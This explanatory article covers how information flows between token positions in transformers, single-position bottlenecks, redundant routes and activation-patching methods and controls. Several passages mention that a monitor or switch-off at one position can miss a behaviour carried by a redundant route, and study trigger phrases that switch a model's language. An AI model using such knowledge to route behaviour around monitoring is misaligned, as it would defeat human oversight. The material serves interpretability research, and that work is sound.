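# Single-Position Bottlenecks in Transformers and Tests for Redundant Routes

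## How information moves between token positions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has its own internal state, a long list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. The network makes its prediction from the last token's state alone, so information from earlier tokens can affect the prediction only if it reaches that state.

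When a model completes a sentence about a landmark with the name of the right city, the landmark's identity may pass through the state at a single token or through several tokens at once. A single-position bottleneck is, roughly, a token position that every path from the source of the information to the behaviour must cross. A redundant route is a second path that can carry the behaviour when someone removes the first. Anyone who hopes to monitor or switch off a behaviour by acting at one place in the network needs to know whether it has a redundant route, because the behaviour would continue through that route. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computation inside neural networks, look for these paths by overwriting internal states and measuring how the output changes.

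### A grid of positions and layers

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes with "Rome". The model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um", so the prompt has ten positions.

| Position | 1 | 2–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
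| Token | The | Colosse (three pieces) | um | is | in | the | city | of |

The model has 80 layers, so we can picture its work on this ten-token prompt as a grid of 800 states, one for each position at each layer.

Each position starts with an embedding, a vector that the network looks up for the token. Every layer then adds two things to that vector, first the output of an attention sublayer and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For position $i$ and layer $\ell$, with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output,

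$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing. Layers use it to pass results to later layers, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so it can hold much more than the identity of the token at that position.

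### Attention and the MLP

An MLP takes the vector at one position and returns a vector for the same position. Normalisation, a rescaling step in each layer, also acts on each position separately. With only these components, the state at position 10 would depend only on the word "of" and its place in the sentence, and the model would have no basis for predicting Rome rather than Paris.

Attention supplies the missing connection. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the state at every position by three matrices that training has fixed, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position 10, the head takes the dot product of the query at position 10 with the key at each of the ten positions; the better a key matches the query, the larger the number. A function called softmax turns the ten numbers into positive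 weights that add up to one. The head then sums the ten values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 10. In symbols, for a head whose queries and keys have $d$ dimensions,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

If $A_{10,5}$ is 0.8, the value from position 5 has four fifths of the weight in the mixture that this head writes at position 10. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. They also show that the heads of a layer add their outputs, so an experimenter can remove or replace one head without changing the others in that layer.

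Researchers have long worked from the premise that attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings, et al., 2023) builds a method on this premise, and *Sightline* (Xu, Li, et al., 2026) proves a version of it, with a computer-checked proof. A small change at an earlier position can alter a head's output at a later one through the earlier position's value or key, and both effects are multiplied by the attention weight between the two positions. If no chain of attention links connects two positions, a small change at the first has no effect on the second.

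However, attention weights are a poor measure of how much the output depends on a piece of text. Xu and colleagues also show that a head can put heavy weight on text that doesn't affect the output, and that text with very little weight can determine it. Their account is incomplete for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. Those layers also move information along the sequence, so a map of attention links alone would miss some of that movement.

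### What the causal mask rules out

Models that generate text from left to right apply a causal mask, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding weight becomes zero. Position 5 can therefore draw only on positions 1 to 5. Its state may contain a prediction of later words, but no information from the words themselves.

Position 1 can't provide a second route, because its state depends only on "The" and is the same whether the sentence goes on to the Colosseum or the Eiffel Tower. Positions 2 to 4 hold pieces of the name. "Colosse" nearly identifies it, so a head at position 10 could read those positions directly and bypass position 5. The other candidates are positions 6 to 9. A path from position 5 to position 10 can pass through any subset of these four, in order, including none or all of them, which gives 16 possibilities.

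No other position can substitute for position 10. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that only the last position has access to the entire input, which makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on all of it.

Depth also limits information flow, because a head in layer 3 can use only what earlier positions have computed by layer 3. It cannot use their results from layer 10, even when the model is generating text word by word and has already computed them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, attributes this restriction to training. Since no position needs a deeper result from an earlier one, the network can process all positions of a training text in parallel, layer by layer. Every path therefore runs forward through the text and upward through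 the layers, and each move to a new position takes one layer.

The restriction can create redundancy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a head may have to compute something itself even though an earlier position also computes it, because the earlier position reaches the result only in a deeper layer. The same information can then exist at two positions without either having copied it from the other. The architecture alone therefore gives a researcher who has found one path some reason to suspect another.

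### From the last state to a word

After the final layer, the network multiplies the state by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model computes logits at all ten positions, but only those at position 10 are used to predict the word after "of", so position 10 is the readout position. To produce a second word, the software appends the first to the prompt and runs the model again.

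Everything relevant to the next word must fit into the final state at the last token, and it does not always fit. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that certain pairs of different inputs can produce final states there that are arbitrarily close together. With the limited numerical precision of real systems, the model then gives the same answer to both.

Experimenters usually want to know how far an intervention has moved the model from one answer towards another, so they subtract the first answer's logit from the second's, here the logit of "Paris" from that of "Rome". This logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A difference of 3 means Rome is about 20 times as probable as Paris, a difference of 0 means they are equally probable, and a negative value favours Paris. A single logit is less reliable because a state with a large norm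 can raise the logits of all tokens together, as Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) note in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. Subtraction cancels any shift that both answers share. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the standard measure, partly because it can also detect components that make the correct answer less likely.

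### Two runs and one exchanged state

The mask and the attention links show where information could travel. To find out which states the answer depends on, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the fact of interest. The clean input produces the behaviour under study and the corrupted input does not. They record the internal states from one run, then rerun the model on the other input and replace the state at one chosen position and layer with the recorded one. The model then computes the rest as usual. If the answer changes, the replaced state carried something that the answer depends on.

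Lincroft and colleagues paired the Colosseum prompt with "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In layer 20, they replaced the state at position 5 of the Colosseum prompt with the state at "Tower". This changed only one of the 800 cells, but the model now answered "Paris". Positions 2 to 4 still held their pieces of "Colosseum", and the name could have reached positions 6 to 10 over the previous twenty or so layers, but whatever these positions held was not enough to keep the answer at Rome.

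Lincroft and colleagues caution that this result does not establish that the information sits only at position 5, or that the same position and layer would matter for another pair of prompts. The top answer is also a coarse measure. "Paris" ranks first as soon as it scores higher than "Rome" and every other word, and only the logit difference would show whether the exchange moved the model all the way to its usual Eiffel Tower result or barely past the midpoint.

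Researchers can corrupt an input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of naming another landmark, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

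### Following the Colosseum to Rome

Experiments of this sort on many prompts have produced a fairly detailed account of how such a fact reaches the prediction. In this account, the process begins at the last token of the subject, here position 5, which is the first position whose state can reflect the whole name. Geva and colleagues examined that position in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They applied the unembedding step to its intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens, and looked at the 50 highest-ranking tokens. In the upper-middle layers, close to half of these were words associated with the subject, far more than at the other positions they checked. The Colosseum prompt fits the pattern. In layer 40 of the Llama model, "Rome" is among the ten highest-ranking tokens at position 5, although the next word in the text is "is".

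The logit lens shows only that the information is present. Meng and colleagues tested whether the model uses it, with 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single clean state at the last subject token in layer 15 regained 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at this position regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

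Later work provides stronger evidence for the importance of the last subject token than for how attention and MLPs divide the work there. In models based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the last subject token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds an important early site at the last subject token in four masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks and generally have no causal mask. The causal mask is therefore probably not the only reason information about a name gathers at its last token, though some diffusion models start from the weights of left-to-right models and could have inherited the pattern.

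The next stage takes place at position 10. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject (the equivalent of "is in the city of") lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in later layers. This order suggests that the last position first acquires the relation (that the answer must be the city where something stands), and that attention heads then use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions.

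The layer at which information reaches the readout position depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* places this transfer around layer 30 for facts about a subject, but around layers 10 to 15 when the model completes a common phrase from memory. Swapping the state at the source position after the transfer may have no effect, because the readout position already contains the information.

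A loss of up to 60 percent also leaves much of the probability intact. Geva and colleagues cut only the direct links from the subject to the last position, and only within a window of layers. The remaining information could have reached the last position in other layers or through the words in between, which correspond to positions 6 to 9.

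## What a single-position bottleneck is

To determine whether the Colosseum's identity can reach the last token through positions 6 to 9, we can look for paths in a graph with one node for each position at each layer. Following Jin, Dong and Li (2026) in *RIFT*, we can write $(\ell, i)$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 for the embeddings. Each node receives a link from the same position in the previous layer, through the residual stream, and a link from every earlier position in that layer, through attention. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) uses a similar graph and leaves out MLPs and normalisation, which add no links.

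A path runs from the source node $(0,s)$ to the output node $(L,t)$, where $s$ is the source position, $t$ the readout position and $L$ the number of layers. It takes one link per layer, so it visits exactly one position at each layer:

$$s = j_0 \le j_1 \le \dots \le j_L = t$$

A node is a cut if every such path goes through it, so removing it leaves no path from source to output. A position $p$ is a single-position bottleneck from layer $a$ to layer $b$ if its node at each of those layers is a cut, meaning that every such path has $j_\ell = p$ for all $\ell$ from $a$ to $b$.

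Even if every path passes through position $p$, the state at $p$ in any single layer may not be a cut. Suppose one path passes through $p$ only at layer 5 and another only at layer 9. Replacing the state at $p$ at layer 5 blocks the first path but not the second. Replacing it at all layers from 5 to 9 blocks both.

### Paths that never meet

The number of paths is usually enormous. Jin and colleagues give it as

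$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

For the Colosseum prompt, an 80-layer model has about 31 million paths from position 5 to position 10. If they all share a node, they provide no redundancy. Redundancy depends on how many paths can run from source to output without sharing a node in between.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, for two nodes with no direct link between them, the smallest number of other nodes whose removal disconnects them equals the largest number of paths between them that share only their endpoints. So if the source in a transformer can reach the output, but not through a direct link, either some intermediate node lies on every path or at least two paths share no intermediate node. The theorem rules out a third case, in which every two paths share an intermediate node but no such node lies on all of them, because one could always recombine pieces of those paths into two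 that share none.

"No redundant route" past a node means that every path in the graph from the source to the output goes through that node. If two such paths share only their endpoints, no node between the source and the output is a bottleneck.

### A graph with three positions

Consider a three-layer transformer with a three-token prompt, where position 1 holds the source token and position 3 is the readout position. The causal mask allows six paths from $(0,1)$ to $(3,3)$. Suppose that, after training, only three attention links carry the source information. Position 2 receives it from position 1 in layers 1 and 2, and position 3 receives it from position 2 in layer 3. With the residual stream, these links leave only paths A and B.

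| Path | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | position 2 | position 2 | position 3 |
| B | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 |
| C (needs an extra link) | position 1 | position 1 | position 3 |

Paths A and B occupy different positions at layer 1, so neither position is a cut there. Both paths pass through position 2 at layer 2, which makes the node $(2,2)$ the only cut between the two endpoints. The model therefore has no redundant route around $(2,2)$.

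Adding one attention link, from position 1 to position 3 in layer 3, creates path C, which never visits position 2. Removing $(2,2)$ blocks A and B but not C. Because A and C share only their endpoints, removing any single intermediate node no longer disconnects the source from the output. A researcher would have to remove two nodes, such as positions 1 and 2 at layer 2.

Position 2 has the same state at every layer with or without the extra link, so studying that position alone would not reveal the bypass.

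### Guaranteed and learned cuts

Softmax gives every permitted attention link a positive weight, so strictly speaking all the paths exist in every causal transformer. Jin and colleagues show that a network with at least two layers contains $t-s+1$ paths from source position $s$ to readout position $t$ that share no links. For each position from $s$ to $t$, one path moves there in the first layer, stays until the last layer and then moves to $t$. These paths also share no intermediate nodes. For example, there are six such paths between "um" at position 5 and "of" at position 10.

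The ordinary causal mask therefore never creates a bottleneck between a source token and a later readout position. A bottleneck can arise only if training leaves the links on every other path too weak to matter. Researchers have to find it by experiment, and it may exist for some prompts but not others.

The endpoints, however, can have guaranteed cuts. The readout position after the last layer is a cut for every next-token prediction, because the model computes the prediction from that state alone. If the information enters through a single token, that token's embedding is a cut at layer 0. "Colosseum" has no such cut because it occupies four tokens, and replacing the embedding of "um" leaves the other three in place. The guaranteed cuts exist whatever the model has learned, so finding one in an experiment is not evidence of what it learned.

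The architecture guarantees a bottleneck at the readout position only after the last attention sublayer. Before that, attention can still bring in the information from other positions. The last token of the language-switching trigger that Kulumba and colleagues study is also the readout position, so the architecture guarantees a bottleneck there at the top of the network but not in earlier layers.

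It also covers only one predicted token. When the model generates a second token, the new last position can attend directly to all the earlier ones, so the information need not pass through the old readout position. The old final state can pass on much less information. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), results from deep layers can re-enter lower layers only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries.

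Some models use a more restrictive mask, such as sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to nearby ones. Li and Guo prove that the set of positions that can influence one another then grows with depth until it stops changing. Such a mask can create a cut without any learning. If the source lies at the limit of what the readout position can reach, the only path between them takes the longest permitted step in every layer.

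### Why the layers matter

In the three-position graph without the extra link, the source information has a cut at position 1 at layer 0, at position 2 at layer 2, and at position 3 at layer 3. Position 2 is a bottleneck at layer 2 but not at the layers on either side, so a bottleneck claim is incomplete unless it specifies the layers.

A token's information can usually still be read at its source position after another position has collected it. Here the nodes $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ can still contain the token's identity, but without the extra link no path leads from them to the output, so replacing the state at $(2,1)$ has no effect. A researcher who tested position 1 only at layer 2 might conclude that the model never needed it, even though replacing its embedding would have removed the behaviour entirely.

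Finding a cut at a late layer also doesn't show how the information got there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state copied from the clean run already includes the results of that run's earlier layers. Node $(2,2)$ passes every test for a cut even though the source information reaches it by two paths, so a defence that blocked only one of them would fail.

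### Decodable, sufficient or the only route

Researchers' claims about information at a position vary in strength. The weakest is that they can decode the information there, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states. Like the logit lens, a probe does not show whether the model uses the information. For example, in some models researchers can decode rhyme information at a position whose state does not affect the rhyme.

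A position is sufficient if its state can produce the behaviour. Restoring tests this by putting the clean state into a corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns. For the position to be a bottleneck, the information must also have no other route through the model. Ablating, which puts a corrupted state into a clean run, gives more direct evidence about other routes, but Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic gates to show why neither test is enough alone. The table applies their reasoning to two positions, A and B, at the same layer.

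| Arrangement | Restoring A alone | Ablating A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A holds the information but the model doesn't use it | behaviour stays absent | behaviour continues |
| Either A or B is enough | behaviour returns | behaviour continues |
| The model needs both A and B | behaviour stays absent | behaviour disappears |
| A is the only route | behaviour returns | behaviour disappears |

When either position alone is enough, B is a redundant route. When the model needs both, ablating A destroys the behaviour even though part of the information travels through B. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Ablating either the head's output or the embedding of "Peace" breaks the completion, even though neither is the neuron's only input.

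Two separate paths are not always redundant. In this case, the behaviour needs both positions, so intervening on A is enough to switch it off, but anyone reading only A will miss the relevant information that B contributes.

If position A is the only route at some layer, it must pass both tests completely. Conversely, if A passes both tests completely, it is the only route for that pair of inputs, provided that the measure captures everything of interest in the output. Every path crosses the layer exactly once, so any path that avoids A must go through another position there. Full recovery means that when A is clean, it makes no difference whether the other positions are clean or corrupted. If ablating A gives the fully corrupted result, the other positions also make no difference when A is corrupted. They therefore contribute nothing to the contrast between these two inputs, though another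 pair might reveal a route through them.

### Where the graph is too coarse

The graph treats each state as one node, but the state is a long vector. Lee and Abdu Jyothi (2026), in *LBI*, apply Menger's theorem with every number in the hidden state as a separate node. The smallest cut between the earlier and later parts of a typical network is then the whole hidden state, because each number has its own independent path across. They get a narrower cut only by designing small experimental models that pass results between groups of layers through 16 numbers. The cross-entropy loss of these models is within 0.16 to 0.35 of that of ordinary models.

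A single-position bottleneck in an ordinary transformer is therefore narrow only in the number of positions it spans. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Kulumba and colleagues study, one node represents a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can carry many signals at once. Finding the node does not show which part of the vector carries the signal of interest, and replacing the whole vector also removes the other signals.

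Links also differ in strength. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) drew a separate link for each attention head, which gives about five million links for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads. They ranked the links by the size of the vector each one adds and kept only the largest. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, roughly 0.1 percent of the links were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1 percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass, and adding more links improved recovery slowly.

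No sharp line separates links that matter from links that don't, so whether a graph contains a cut can depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. A strict threshold might discard the link behind path C and make $(2,2)$ look like a bottleneck, while a looser one would keep the link. Even if a small set of links can produce the answer, the discarded links might also be able to produce it, so Kervadec and colleagues test necessity separately.

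Counting every faint path leads to the opposite error. Attention flow, which adds up what all the paths can carry, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts that Jin and colleagues tested. It mostly measured each token's distance from the end, since early tokens have more paths. Scoring each token by its single strongest path worked much better, and those scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing the token. This suggests that a few strong paths carry most of the influence, but the scores come from attention weights and cannot establish that a weaker path carries none.

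Many automated methods give each component one importance score, summed over the whole text. The resulting graph has no positions, so it cannot represent a single-position bottleneck. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) also show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that when scores are summed, a link with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another can appear unimportant. In GPT-2 small, this kind of cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the links ranked in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in a control comparison.

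In practice, researchers ask how much of a behaviour a proposed set of paths explains. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) argue that requiring all other paths to have exactly zero effect is too strict for modern networks. They instead measure the average effect that the chosen paths leave unexplained. In a two-layer transformer, they tested the standard account of how two attention heads help the model continue a phrase it has already seen. The paths in that account explained only 28.2 percent of the heads' effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current or previous position raised the figure to 48.6 percent.

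An average can also hide inputs on which a neglected path accounts for most of the effect on the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead when rare failures matter, such as when a monitor at one position must catch every instance of a dangerous behaviour.

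## Patching one position at a time

Replacing the state at "um" in layer 20 changed the Llama model's answer from Rome to Paris, but this tested only one of the 800 states in the grid. To find out whether any position is a bottleneck, researchers repeat the replacement at every position and layer, which is called a sweep. The result depends heavily on how they corrupt the input and how they measure the output.

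### The sweep

A sweep that restores clean states has six steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ only in the fact of interest.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the residual stream at every position and layer, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference again.
4. Run the corrupted prompt once more, overwrite the state at one position and layer with the saved clean state, and record the new logit difference.
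5. Repeat step 4 for every other position and layer.
6. Plot the effects as a grid, with positions along one side, layers along the other and a darker colour for a larger effect.

The Colosseum prompt needs 800 patched runs. To ablate instead of restore, the researcher saves the corrupted states and puts them into the clean run one at a time.

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, changing the landmark to the Louvre lets patching trace the landmark's identity, changing "city of" to "country of" lets it trace which attribute the prompt asks for, and translating the prompt into Italian lets it trace the language. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same role in both. Otherwise the researcher has to match positions by role, for example by pairing the last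 token of each name.

Because of the architecture, some cells should show no effect, namely position 1 at any layer, positions 6 to 10 before the first layer, and every position except 10 after the last layer. An effect in any of these cells means the code has a bug. At a layer with a single-position bottleneck, one cell should show nearly the full effect and the other nine almost none, whether the researcher restores or ablates.

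The choice of token to corrupt also affects which components patching finds. A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this partly through three attention heads called name movers, which attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

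Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat a sweep as exploratory. They suggest first patching whole residual-stream states on a narrow set of prompts, then moving to smaller components. To confirm a proposed route, they recommend testing it on a wider set of prompts that varies everything the proposal covers.

### Recovery and mitigation

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so Kulumba and colleagues express each patched result as a percentage of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. With LD for the logit difference,

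$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{mitigation} = 100 - \text{recovery}$$

Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 5 and the corrupted run has −1, a gap of 6. If restoring one clean state raises the corrupted run to 4, the patch regains 5 of the 6 units, so recovery is 83 percent. If ablating one state lowers the clean run to −1.6, the same formula gives a recovery of −10 percent, so mitigation is 110 percent.

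A mitigation above 100 percent means that ablating one state moved the output further from the clean answer than corrupting the input did. This can happen because neither original run contained a corrupted state surrounded by clean ones, and that combination may make later layers favour the wrong answer even more. A mitigation of 110 percent is therefore no stronger evidence for a bottleneck than 100 percent, and it may indicate that the replacement state is disruptive.

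Recovery can also exceed 100 percent. Some attention heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, so a patch that restores the helpful components without the harmful ones scores higher than the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a patch can score near 100 percent even when it fails to restore some helpful components.

Damage to the model can also look like recovery. A badly disrupted model may give both answers similar logits, which puts the logit difference near 0. In the example above, that would count as 17 percent recovery. If the clean and corrupted runs had logit differences of 5 and −5, it would count as 50 percent. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the patch raised the correct answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's.

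Measuring probabilities instead of logits can make one position look more important than it is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so most of the measured effect is attributed to whichever patch brings the answer close to the top. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL using matched prompts, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

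### Restoring and ablating when there are two routes

Restoring a position in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, while ablating it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary, so the two percentages can differ when the information has two routes. The table uses the same clean and corrupted values of 5 and −1, and assumes that positions A and B carry all the relevant information at some layer.

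| How A and B combine | LD after restoring A | Recovery | LD after ablating A | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 5 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Each supplies half | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| The model needs both | −1 | 0% | −1 | 100% |

If either of two positions is enough on its own, an ablation sweep alone will miss both. A restoring sweep alone will miss them if the model needs both.

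When recovery at A is higher than mitigation, the other positions at that layer can partly substitute for A. For example, 90 percent recovery with 30 percent mitigation suggests a substantial redundant route. When mitigation is higher, A depends on the other positions. When the two percentages are equal, the effects are additive.

This comparison requires a corruption that removes the signal but leaves the rest of the model working. If the corruption also disables the components that read A's state, restoring that state will have little effect even when it contains all the information the model needs.

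### What goes in the state's place

Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the subject, using three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this noise with matched replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones, such as another landmark with the same number of tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle-layer MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with matched replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched replacement gave the sharper peak.

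Zhang and Nanda's results on indirect object identification suggest a reason for the discrepancy. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Matched replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of an earlier group of heads that guides the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after matched replacement but only about half of it after noise. The noise seems to have damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, although they call this evidence tentative. They recommend matched prompts wherever a suitable pair exists. Kulumba and colleagues used noise by default in 2026. They also found that it often made the model produce gibberish, and they repeated their main measurements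 with common English words instead of noise.

Zeros and averages are simple alternatives that need no matched prompt. But a vector of zeros has no special meaning to the network, and it erases everything in the state, including general information such as the text being in English. An average over many prompts removes what varies among them and keeps what they share.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that these replacements do two kinds of harm. They delete information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. They can also insert false information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the remaining states in a way the model never met in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To minimise it, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage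 on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the constant $a$ in place, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. The constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the average. Because it contains no information about the prompt, any damage that zeros, averages or states from random prompts cause beyond what this constant causes must come from spoofing.

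Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 17.7 percent as much as using a state from a random prompt, and 33.0 percent as much as using an average. So most of the effect these older methods measured was spoofing. The gap was much smaller for matched prompts, where the optimal constant did 88.9 percent as much damage. The method can also sharpen causal tracing. When Li and Janson used it instead of noise to remove the subject of a factual prompt, the peak effect of attention at the last token doubled.

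These comparisons cover single heads and MLPs in a small model, so they may not apply to the entire residual stream at a position. But they suggest that replacing activations with zeros or noise gives weaker evidence of a bottleneck than replacing them with activations from matched prompts. If the behaviour disappears even with the least harmful replacement, disruption from the replacement itself is a less plausible explanation.

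Ablation with an average or an optimal constant can miss a bottleneck if the prompts used to compute the replacement all contain the feature under study. Suppose a trigger phrase makes a model switch to French, and every prompt contains the trigger. The average state will still carry the trigger signal, and optimizing the constant could make it produce French on its own. Ablation would then show no effect even at a position that is the signal's only route. Including prompts without the trigger avoids this.

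### One layer or every layer

Suppose a researcher ablates position 7 of the Colosseum prompt in layer 20 only. In layer 21, attention at position 7 can read the clean name from position 5 again. Positions 8 to 10 also keep whatever they copied from position 7 in earlier layers. The patch therefore tests only whether every route from the name to the output passes through position 7 at layer 20.

Ablating position 7 at every layer stops it from passing on the landmark's identity at any depth. If the model still answers "Rome", it can answer without position 7. If the answer changes, the position matters, but the test doesn't show in which layers. The test is uninformative at the readout position because every route to the output passes through that position's final state.

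A compromise is to patch a window of adjacent layers, as Meng and colleagues did with MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same MLPs one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effect. This may be because several layers perform a computation that none can complete alone, or because the joint patch stops corrupted information from entering between the patched layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A strong effect from a window can't be credited to its middle layer, because all the layers in the window were patched together.

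If the researcher instead patches the entire residual stream across a window of layers, the patch in the last layer overwrites the earlier patches' effects at that position. The earlier patches can then affect the output only through other positions that attend to the patched position before the last patch.

### Controls

When ablating a position removes a behaviour, the original state at that position may have carried the signal, or the replacement may have disrupted the model more generally. Several controls help distinguish these explanations.

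One control takes the replacement state from an unrelated donor prompt, at the same position and layer. In a restoring experiment, the donor state should recover almost nothing because it contains none of the relevant information. If the clean state recovers 50 percent and the donor state recovers 40, most of the apparent recovery is unrelated to the signal. In an ablation experiment, a donor without the signal should remove the behaviour about as well as the matched prompt does. Checking whether the model still writes coherent text then gives some idea of how much else the patch disrupted.

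A zero vector can serve the same purpose without bringing in another prompt's content. But it disrupts the network more, because a residual stream of zeros is unlike anything the network normally produces. If zeros and a donor state give very different results, the donor result is more reliable.

When a behaviour depends on a phrase, the researcher can also alter the phrase but keep its superficial features. Kulumba and colleagues randomly shuffled the nine tokens of their trigger, and restoring individual attention heads then had almost no effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies the same family of models, uses ten fake Latin triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens per word as the real one. If the effect appears with the real trigger but not with the fake ones, it isn't a general reaction to unexpected Latin.

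### How the method changes the score

Even with good controls, percentages from different studies may not be comparable. Researchers often test a circuit, the set of components and links they believe performs a task, by ablating everything outside it and reporting the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. This percentage is called faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

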